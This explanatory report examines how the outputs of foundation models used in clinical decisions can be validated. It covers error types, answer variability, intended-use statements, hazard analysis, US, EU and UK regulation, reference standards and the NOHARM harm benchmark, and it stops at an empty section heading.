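# Checking the Outputs of Foundation Models in Clinical Decisions: Validation Methods and Their Limits

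## Foundation models in clinical decisions and the two kinds of checking

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT runs on LLMs, and many newer foundation models also read images. Clinicians and patients use these models for suggestions about diagnoses, tests, treatments and how urgently someone needs care.

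Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision, and it is decades older than LLMs. The older tools mostly did one job, such as warning that two drugs interact, so a hospital could test that job. An LLM produces an answer to almost any question, so checking whether its answers can be trusted takes much more work.

### Who uses these models, and for what

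Clinical uses of foundation models include naming likely diagnoses, choosing the next test, choosing a treatment, triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care), summarising records, and reading images such as X-rays. The largest count of such use comes from the United States. On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in JAMA of OpenEvidence, an AI platform where clinicians ask medical questions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the platform received about 271 million questions from 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, in the two and a half years to June 2026. The number of clinicians using it rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026.

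Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment. It concludes that because most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, little is known about how reliable these tools are for choosing a drug or a dose. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions also fell outside the clinician's own field. Three of the JAMA study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and an LLM sorted the questions by purpose, so the breakdown is partly a product of LLM output. The study measured how physicians used the tool and did not assess whether the answers were right.

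Surveys give a broader but rougher picture. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 72% of physicians use at least one AI application. Its headline figure of 81% combines awareness and use, adding the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Summarizing patients' charts was at 28%, and help with diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%. In these questions, "AI" includes more than foundation models.

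Patients also use chatbots, some to diagnose themselves and some to understand lab results (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew Research Center). Nearly all of those users find the information helpful, but that doesn't show it is correct. Their doctors often don't know they are using chatbots. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, while 8% said most of their patients had told them so.

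### A headache

A 41-year-old woman contacts her primary care clinic about a headache that started the day before. She describes it briefly, leaving out that the pain came on suddenly as she lifted a suitcase, peaked within seconds, and was the worst of her life. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain), which can kill quickly, so she needs an urgent scan.

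Her case comes from *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article by clinicians and staff of the company Atman Labs. In the article, she types her complaint into a consumer triage tool. Suppose instead that a nurse at the clinic pastes her message into an LLM and gets the output the article describes. It lists tension-type headache and migraine, and adds subarachnoid haemorrhage when prompted. It advises against a lumbar puncture (drawing spinal fluid through a needle, which can reveal such bleeding) and suggests routine follow-up.

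The main fault there is an error of omission, a failure to recommend something the patient needs. The output neither prompts the nurse to ask how the pain began nor recommends a scan. An error of commission is a recommendation of something harmful or inappropriate. Recommending regular aspirin for the supposed tension headache would be one, since aspirin hinders clotting and the woman is bleeding. A hallucination is content stated as fact that the patient's record, the sources or medical knowledge do not support. An example might be "gradual onset" in the nurse's summary when nobody had asked how the pain began. This would be especially harmful because it would remove the reason for anyone to ask later.

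Omissions may well be the most common of these errors. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of 4,249 management decisions in which omissions made up 76.6% of errors. Omissions are also hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to object to. Hallucinations are hard to notice because an invented detail such as "gradual onset" looks like something a doctor would write. Kim, Jeong and colleagues point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a March 2025 preprint, that false medical content often uses correct terminology and apparently coherent logic, so only a reader who knows the subject is likely to notice it.

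### Why a fluent answer can be false

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then adjust it further to favour answers that people rate highly. Many products now add a web search or written-out reasoning before the answer, but the model still produces the answer token by token. None of these steps guarantees that a sentence is true.

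The woman's headache is a difficult case because most headaches are harmless. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that training a model to continue the most probable text doesn't by itself train it to act safely when the safe answer concerns an improbable disease. They don't think the model lacks the knowledge, and they cite a test on simulated headache consultations in which models given a complete history identified the correct diagnosis with 97.5% accuracy. Their argument explains well how such an error could arise, but a training objective doesn't determine how a finished model behaves. Later training can reward questions about sudden onset, so how often a given model produces them needs to be measured.

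Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for hallucination based on how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two more explanations. The first is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can favour agreement over truth. The second is that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 under their formal definition. The proof does not establish how often models hallucinate on the questions a clinic might ask.

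### Same question, different answer

The software usually picks each token at random, giving more probable tokens a higher chance, so the same question can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, but answers can still differ. Tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and everything after that token may then change.

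*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested whether commercial deployments reproduce their own assessments. The researchers built 70 prompts from public US Food and Drug Administration documents on blood glucose meters. They sent each prompt to 14 deployments five times on each of two days, using byte-identical requests with temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Deployments failed to reproduce their own assessments on between 0 and 18 prompts, and GPT-6 Luna through Azure OpenAI had the most failures. However, the study used regulatory documents rather than patient cases.

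In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from real patients to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each in fresh sessions. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the webpages that GPT-5.4 cited, overlap between repeats averaged only 17–18%. For clinical concepts, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals, it was about 62–66%. A typical answer added six or seven concepts, so two answers to the same question would share about five. Most of the clinical content therefore recurs, but a diagnosis as serious as haemorrhage could appear in one answer and be missing from the next.

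A model's answers can also depend on how users reach it. Researchers mostly test models through a programming interface (API), whereas patients use an app with its own hidden instructions. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's answers included a request for more information in 54% of runs through the API, 76% in ordinary ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health. With GPT-5.4, the rate was higher through the API (77%) than in ChatGPT (52%). Current models' answers therefore often include such requests, which qualifies Sivanathan and colleagues' account, though the requests may not be for the detail that matters. Tests through the API may also misjudge what patients see in the app.

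Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions. They kept a rewording only if it and the original logically implied each other, then had an LLM screen the results and a clinical expert audit them. Answers from the 16 open models they tested could still change even though the meaning had not, and extra training on medical text did not reliably help. They also cite earlier work in which the performance of Llama 2, a model from 2023, varied by 8–50% with phrasing and by 5–18% with the order of the information. Those Llama 2 figures are too old to be taken as a description of current models.

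Some of this variation is only stylistic. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that small models reworded nearly every repeated answer, while a measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. This is only partly reassuring, because similarity scores can miss differences that a clinician would notice. Alkaeed and colleagues note that "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" may score as similar. Physicians also vary. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that the median standard deviation of physicians' ratings ranged from 0.77 to 1.39 across four scenarios, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the models.

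A consistent answer can still be wrong. Gemma 2, the smallest model in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), was the most consistent model tested but the least accurate, at 33.0–43.5%. A nurse who reruns the headache question and gets "migraine" again has learned very little about whether that answer is right.

### Validating a system and checking an answer

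Suppose a hospital runs an LLM on 1,000 past cases and finds 980 answers right. This is system validation: testing whether a tool performs well enough, over many cases, for a stated use. The hospital can now compare the tool with a rival or with its own staff, and decide whether to use it at all. The nurse, however, has one answer on her screen, and 98% does not tell her whether it is one of the 20 wrong ones. She has to do output checking, which means judging whether one particular answer about one patient is right before anyone acts on it. At the volume of OpenEvidence, an error rate of 2% would mean more than five million wrong answers. (The 2% is invented for the example; the JAMA study measured no error rate.)

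The average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. If ten of 1,000 patients with headache have a bleed, a tool that sends all 1,000 to routine follow-up is right about 990 of them, so its accuracy is 99%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone, is 100%. But its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it correctly flags, is zero, because it misses all ten bleeds.

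Small samples can also mislead because their estimates are imprecise. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports that 36 of 54 hospital clinicians (66.7%) surveyed in August and September 2025 used AI in their work, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.4% to 77.8%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true figure in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. It accounts only for chance in sampling, not for other limitations, such as all 54 clinicians working at one medical centre. If the imaginary headache tool had caught all ten bleeds, the interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to about 70%.

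A clinic that skipped validation and checked every answer instead would be relying on people who, according to the OpenEvidence figures, often ask about fields they don't practise in. They would have to notice what an answer leaves out and resist the common tendency to accept a machine's advice (automation bias). A nurse who finds no mistakes in fifty answers can't tell whether the tool is accurate or she is unable to see its mistakes. Testing the tool against known answers can distinguish the two. It can also help her decide what to check. If validation shows that a tool tends to omit urgent referrals, she knows to ask how the headache began, regardless of the tool's answer.

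### Correct, safe, and better for patients

People who call an AI tool "validated" may mean that its outputs are correct, that its outputs are safe to act on, or that patients do better when their clinicians have the tool.

The two kinds of checking can give different results for the same output. If the output for the woman with the headache lists subarachnoid haemorrhage third, a scorer who gives credit for the true diagnosis anywhere on the list will mark it correct, but she could still die from following the advice to wait. An output that wrongly named meningitis but sent her straight to hospital would be incorrect, yet it would quite possibly save her life, because doctors there could find the bleed. If the nurse was always going to telephone and ask about the onset, neither output would change what happens to her.

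Sivanathan and colleagues summarise a 2026 study that shows the same separation in practice, using an LLM-based support system in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics. The system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but actively harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, most often an inappropriate medication. If both percentages count the same encounters, the guidance both matched the guidelines and was harmful in at least 6.8% of them. Follow-up review found no adverse patient outcomes from the harmful advice, but answering the third question requires a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians worked without the system.

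## Defining the use, the hazards and the legal duty to show evidence

Intended use is the stated task, users, patients and setting for which a developer or hospital offers a tool. An intended-use statement precise enough to test also gives the tool's inputs, what happens to its output and which uses are prohibited. A claim that a tool is "good at headaches" is too vague to test because it leaves open which patients the test cases should come from, what information the tool receives and who acts on its answer.

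### Writing a statement that a test can fail

Suppose the clinic that received the woman's message about her headache wants an LLM to help its triage nurse. A first draft might read "The tool supports clinicians in managing headache." No result could ever show that the tool had failed to do that. Here is a version that a test could contradict:

> The tool reads a written message from an adult who has contacted a primary care clinic about a new headache, and the patient's age, diagnoses and medication list. It drafts questions for a triage nurse to ask and suggests one of three levels of urgency: emergency department now, appointment today, or routine appointment. The nurse phones the patient and decides the urgency before anyone replies. Nobody may use the tool for children, patients with a recent head injury, or messages in languages other than English. Nobody may use it to choose drugs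 or to reply to patients directly.

Each phrase determines part of the test. The test cases have to be messages as patients write them, including some that leave out the sudden onset. The three levels of urgency give the scorer definite categories to mark against. Because a nurse makes the decision, the clinic has to test nurses using the tool as well as the tool alone. It also has to test the exclusions, because an LLM will answer a question about a child's headache unless something stops it.

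Evidence for one use does not automatically support a similar one. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, illustrate this with software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A 2016 study showed high sensitivity and specificity against the judgement of ophthalmologists. This supports the claim that the software detects the disease in photographs, but further testing is needed to show whether it can guide referrals in a particular clinic. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee propose that institutions write a "Validity Case", which links the evidence to the uses it permits and sets out what happens if the evidence falls short, such as narrowing the use or reviewing past decisions.

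Changing one element of the statement can change the evidence a clinic needs. If there is no nurse and the patient reads the suggested urgency herself, the tool has to get her to mention the sudden onset without a nurse's help, and she has to understand and follow the advice. A test with complete, professionally written case descriptions would not measure either of these, so the developer would need to watch ordinary people use the tool.

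The order of events also matters. In the statement above, the nurse sees the tool's suggestion before deciding, so the tool gives a first opinion. If she telephoned the patient and recorded her own decision before seeing the suggestion, the tool would give a second opinion. The clinic could then count how often the tool changed a wrong decision to a right one, and how often it did the reverse. With a first opinion, the nurse makes no unaided decision, so the clinic needs to compare her decisions with those of a separate group of nurses working without the tool. A first opinion can also influence which questions the nurse asks.

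### Working through the hazards

Medical device makers usually analyse hazards under an international standard, ISO 14971. They rate each possible harm by its probability and its severity, as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains. They then choose a control for each serious risk and check that it works. For the headache tool, part of the analysis might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Severity | Likelihood before the control | Control | Test of the control |
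|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft omits the question about onset and suggests a routine appointment | Death or lasting brain damage | Occasional | A fixed question about onset, separate from the LLM, which the nurse must answer before closing the case | Give nurses faulty drafts in simulated calls and count how many patients they send for a scan |
| The draft contains an invented "gradual onset" | Death or lasting brain damage | Rare | The screen shows the patient's own words beside each stated fact | Plant invented details and count how many the nurses remove |
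| The tool suggests the emergency department for an ordinary migraine | Needless scans and a crowded department | Frequent | The nurse can lower the urgency after the call | Use cases of known migraine and count the needless referrals that remain |
| A parent writes about a child | Possibly death | Occasional | Software checks the date of birth and blocks the case | Submit messages about children, some from a parent's own account |

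The last test would probably expose a weak control. If a mother writes from her own account, the software checks her date of birth and lets the message through.

The clinic can start with words like "occasional", but numbers are better where it can get them. Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients with headache, ten of whom have a bleed. Suppose the tool's drafts miss three of the ten, and the nurse follows the draft in two of those three cases. Two patients in every 1,000 then stay at home with a bleed, which is ten a year at 5,000 messages a year. A fixed question that caught nine of those ten would leave one missed bleed a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many bleeds the nurses miss without the tool, so the clinic should measure that first.

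The figure of nine out of ten also needs evidence. If nurses caught the problem in all of 30 simulated calls, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 88%. The clinic would need 36 calls without a failure to put the lower bound above 90%. Even then, nurses who know they are in a simulation may be more careful than nurses at the end of a long shift.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

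A developer can do all this voluntarily. Whether the law requires it depends, in the United States, mainly on whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support from that category. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four criteria that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies. Software has to meet all four to escape regulation as a device:

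1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

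The fourth criterion is the hardest for an LLM to meet. FDA recommends that developers tell the professional what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, and what data they used. The output should also identify relevant unknowns about the patient, such as missing data. The full guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), adds that the professional should be able to see how the logic applied to this patient. An LLM can write an explanation on request, but Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, warns that this explanation is also generated text and may not record how the model reached its conclusion. The criterion concerns what developers intend clinicians to be able to do, and whether clinicians can do it is a separate empirical question.

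Time pressure counts against a tool under the same criterion. FDA reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA's requirements, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Software for choosing a care pathway can also avoid them if the patient has chronic low back pain, but not if the patient has acute back pain after an injury.

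Those lighter examples rely on a policy that FDA introduced in January 2026. A tool that gives one specific answer, rather than a list of options, fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The policy matters for LLMs because one of FDA's examples is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Such software may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. FDA described the new guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) calls the changes more measured than some people had expected.

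The headache tool very probably remains a device because it suggests a single level of urgency and the decision can't wait if the patient has a bleed. The version without a nurse would be a device because the exclusion covers only software for health care professionals. Under separate policies, FDA does not enforce the requirements for some low-risk software aimed at patients.

When FDA requires review, the developer must supply the evidence. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of products and higher-risk products go through other routes, some of which require much more clinical data.

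### FDA's position on generative AI and planned changes

FDA has no final policy specific to generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, whose web page says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the key guidance took years to arrive after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

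The central idea of FDA's discussion paper is to judge a function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA's examples: advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice about whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the tool only provides information. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure, so a headache tool could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

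Under this approach, the developer would first run the product through a set of standard tests and then confirm its performance with real or simulated patients. The developer would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the foundation model inside it. Lenz points out that developers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a product's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for software with such varied outputs. She thinks this should come before any discussion of testing methods.

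The foundation model may also change after the product goes on sale. For changes the developer can foresee, FDA already accepts a predetermined change control plan. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the developer submits the plan with the original application and can then make the changes it covers without a new submission. A plan for the headache tool might allow a newer LLM if the tool still flagged a required share of bleeds in a fixed set of cases. Extending the tool to children would change its intended use and require a new application. Plans work less well when the company that makes the underlying LLM alters it without warning, and FDA has asked for suggestions on how device makers should detect and respond to such changes.

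The number of generative AI devices FDA has authorised depends on the definition. After the paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 authorised devices with an AI component were generative AI devices. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, cites an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as a supervised LLM function. It also describes the product as a conversational front end around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. Under either definition, US regulators have very little experience of approving tools whose medical advice comes from an LLM.

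### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that a professional can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The headache tool could well be in class III. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, which is an independent assessor.

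A device that needs such a certificate and uses AI also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. As Mukundan and colleagues summarise, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover risk management, testing, data quality, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed relying more on the device rules instead. Because the date may change, the current legal text is a safer source for it than older summaries. Separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but they do not require proof that a model gives safe medical advice.

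The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain. These older rules put some diagnostic software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, so a tool may face less outside scrutiny in Great Britain than in the EU. In its 2023 guidance on writing an intended purpose for software, the MHRA asks for much the same elements as the headache statement contains. The MHRA also explained that year that an LLM adapted for or directed at medical purposes is likely to be a device, while a general-purpose LLM whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be one.

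### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

Under the MHRA's distinction, general-purpose chatbots escape device law because regulators judge intended use largely by what the developer claims. A company that sells a headache triage app has to produce evidence. A patient may get the same advice from a general chatbot whose terms rule out medical use, although nobody had to show a device regulator that the advice was safe. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside FDA's remit. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

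FDA's view that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive would not close this gap by itself, because it applies to software that is already a device. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight would reflect how people use chatbots, but it would be difficult to apply because a regulator can't easily require a company to test every medical question a user might ask a general tool.

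A nurse who pastes a patient's message into a general chatbot creates the same gap inside the clinic, because the developer has stated no medical use and supplied no evidence for one. The clinic then has to either write the intended-use statement and do the testing itself or forbid the practice.

### What falls to hospitals and physicians

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group. The two organizations recommend that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI tools, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it, but it gives hospitals a reason to ask vendors how they tested a tool and on which patients.

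Ashoo quotes an April 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US physicians. The federation considers physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI and believes they should be accountable for any resulting harm. It recognises that they may be unable to explain how a system reached its advice, but still expects them to justify their decisions. The policy is a recommendation to the state boards, and courts decide malpractice claims separately.

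Many health care providers think this burden should fall on developers instead. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups have lobbied FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for system validation, since physicians don't have time to run thousands of test cases. It is less convincing for output checking, because the developer isn't there when a patient mentions something that contradicts the device's advice.

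### The argument over how strict the rules should be

FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflicted. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues for lighter rules because these tools could expand access to care in underserved communities, and poorly designed rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. A tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is indeed different from one that tells them to change a drug dose today.

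Innolitics also argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model, which may be out of date by the time the product is on sale, and that such a study can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. It would therefore like FDA to accept less evidence before launch in return for continuous monitoring afterwards. FDA has asked for comments on this exchange.

Advocates of stricter rules doubt that companies will meet their obligations under that arrangement. In testimony to an FDA committee in November 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen called for oversight stricter than current requirements. Owens told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that FDA is considering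 tighter controls on tools for patients because patients are less likely than clinicians to notice a mistake.

The stricter side has the better argument where the harm is rare and severe. Suppose clinicians review a random 100 of the headache tool's outputs each month. With the invented figures used above, the drafts miss three bleeds in every 1,000 messages, so the reviewers would see a missed bleed about once every three or four months, and they might not recognise it. A developer could test the tool on 300 past haemorrhage cases before launch and learn far more in a week, without putting a patient at risk. Waiting for evidence from ordinary use is much easier to defend for a tool that suggests creams for poison ivy.

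## Deciding what counts as a correct, incomplete or harmful answer

Testing the headache tool on 300 past haemorrhage cases is easy in one respect, because a scan has already shown what was wrong with each patient. Most clinical questions have no such confirmed answer. If a doctor asks whether to start a second blood pressure drug now or wait for a kidney test, several replies may be acceptable, while others may leave out something important or be dangerous. Before scoring the replies, the tester has to choose a reference standard, which is the judgement or finding that each output is scored against.

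### Where the right answer comes from

The most objective standard is a diagnosis that later tests confirm, but records contain confirmed diagnoses only for patients whom doctors investigated. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients with headache have a bleed, and doctors scan the patients they are worried about and find eight of the ten. The other two go home with "tension headache" in their records. A tool that flags seven of the eight and neither of the other two appears to have a sensitivity of 88%, but its true sensitivity is 70%. If it had flagged the two missed bleeds, the tester would have counted them as false alarms. Following up every patient for a few months, scanned or not, removes most of this error.

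Judging an answer by the diagnosis confirmed later can also mislead. The woman with the headache did have a bleed, but her message left out the sudden onset, so the right answer to it was to ask how the pain began rather than to name subarachnoid haemorrhage. A confirmed diagnosis also doesn't settle which drug to give or how soon to see the patient.

Clinical guidelines cover those decisions, and anyone can look up whether an answer follows them. But most guidelines deal with one condition at a time, so an answer can follow the guideline for a patient's arthritis and still recommend a painkiller that damages her failing kidneys. The system in the Kenyan clinics almost always matched local guidelines and still gave some harmful advice. Guidelines also differ between countries and change over time, so the tester has to name the edition.

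The easiest standard to obtain is whatever the treating clinician did, because hospitals already have millions of records of those decisions. But this standard rewards a tool for copying clinicians' mistakes as well as their good decisions. If a nurse told a patient who needed a scan to wait, a tool that recommended the scan would lose a point.

A panel of experts can judge decisions that no test or guideline settles, and can accept more than one good answer. But panels are expensive, and their members may disagree or share the habits of the hospitals where they trained. Members also know only what is in the case description. For the headache tool, a sensible tester would use follow-up to find out who had a bleed, and a panel to decide how urgent each message was given the information available.

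### How NOHARM scores an answer

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a panel to score complete answers, action by action. Their benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), consists of electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who reads the chart and replies without seeing the patient. The researchers selected 149 candidates from 4,356 Stanford Health Care consultations, changed details that could identify patients, and kept a case only if every specialist reviewer approved both the case and its recommendations. That left 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties.

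In 61% of cases, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details. Some changes only added acceptable alternatives, so 61% is not the original specialists' error rate. But a tester who had used the specialists' original replies as the answer key would have marked those alternatives as errors.

The researchers then had eight LLMs propose appropriate and inappropriate actions a doctor might take in each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each option, giving 12,747 ratings in total. At least two of the three were specialists.

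The rating scale combines two older ones. Raters use the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to judge whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, without considering cost, and World Health Organization definitions to judge how severe a harm is.

| Rating | Judgement | What counts as an error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
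| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

The same action can get opposite ratings in different cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of sending someone to the emergency department for an uncomplicated urinary infection, which is inappropriate. For a headache that peaked within seconds, sending the person there would surely get a 9, and regular aspirin would probably get a 1.

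An LLM marks each answer by picking out the actions in it and matching them to the rated list, and a second LLM call corrects its work. This makes the benchmark quick to rerun on new models, but the marker often records an omission when an answer implies an action without stating it. A dangerous suggestion that matches nothing on the list would have no rating.

### Severe harm in the two versions

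The first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, covered 31 models. Following the worst model's advice could cause severe harm in 22% of cases, or one in 4.5 on average, compared with about 9%, or one in 11.5, for the best model. Recommending nothing could cause severe harm in 29% of cases, or one in 3.5, so even the worst model was safer than that. Wu and colleagues called the 4.5, 11.5 and 3.5 figures the "number needed to harm". Doctors normally use that term for the extra harm compared with some alternative, so readers used to that meaning could easily misread these figures.

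Omissions made up about half of all harmful errors and 76.6% of severe ones. People often confuse these figures. Sivanathan and colleagues give the 76.6% as a share of all errors, and Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, gives it as a share of all harmful errors. The difference matters because a clinician with one minute to check an answer should spend most of it looking for omissions if she is trying to prevent severe harm.

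A revised version came out in July 2026. It adds ten variants of each case, with changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items. Its main results cover 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, against 37% for doing nothing, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, identify the best general model as GPT-5.5, at 8.9%, and the worst as Llama 4 Maverick. The clinical tools did better, at 2.9% to 5.4%, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

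Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable, so the drop from 9% to 2.9% does not show progress since 2025. The rate for recommending nothing rose from 29% to 37% between versions, and because that answer never changes, only changes to the benchmark can explain the rise.

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools in the July version. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own tool came first, with the 2.9% rate, while Lazarus reports that Doximity's did. A hospital choosing among the four can ignore both claims.

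Other studies disagree about whether clinical tools beat general models. Palmer describes a June 2026 study from NYU Langone Health in which two clinical tools did worse than general models on three sets of questions. Soon afterwards, physicians in another study rated OpenEvidence above three general models on more than 600 questions that the company had supplied. Jean Feng, the second study's lead author, suggested that the choice of questions and how answers were judged might explain the conflict.

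NOHARM measures the harm that could result if a clinician treated the answer as complete and followed it, so these percentages are not shares of patients harmed. The cases are puzzling but mostly not urgent, so the rates may not apply to an emergency department or to a simple sore throat.

### Recommending more, or recommending less

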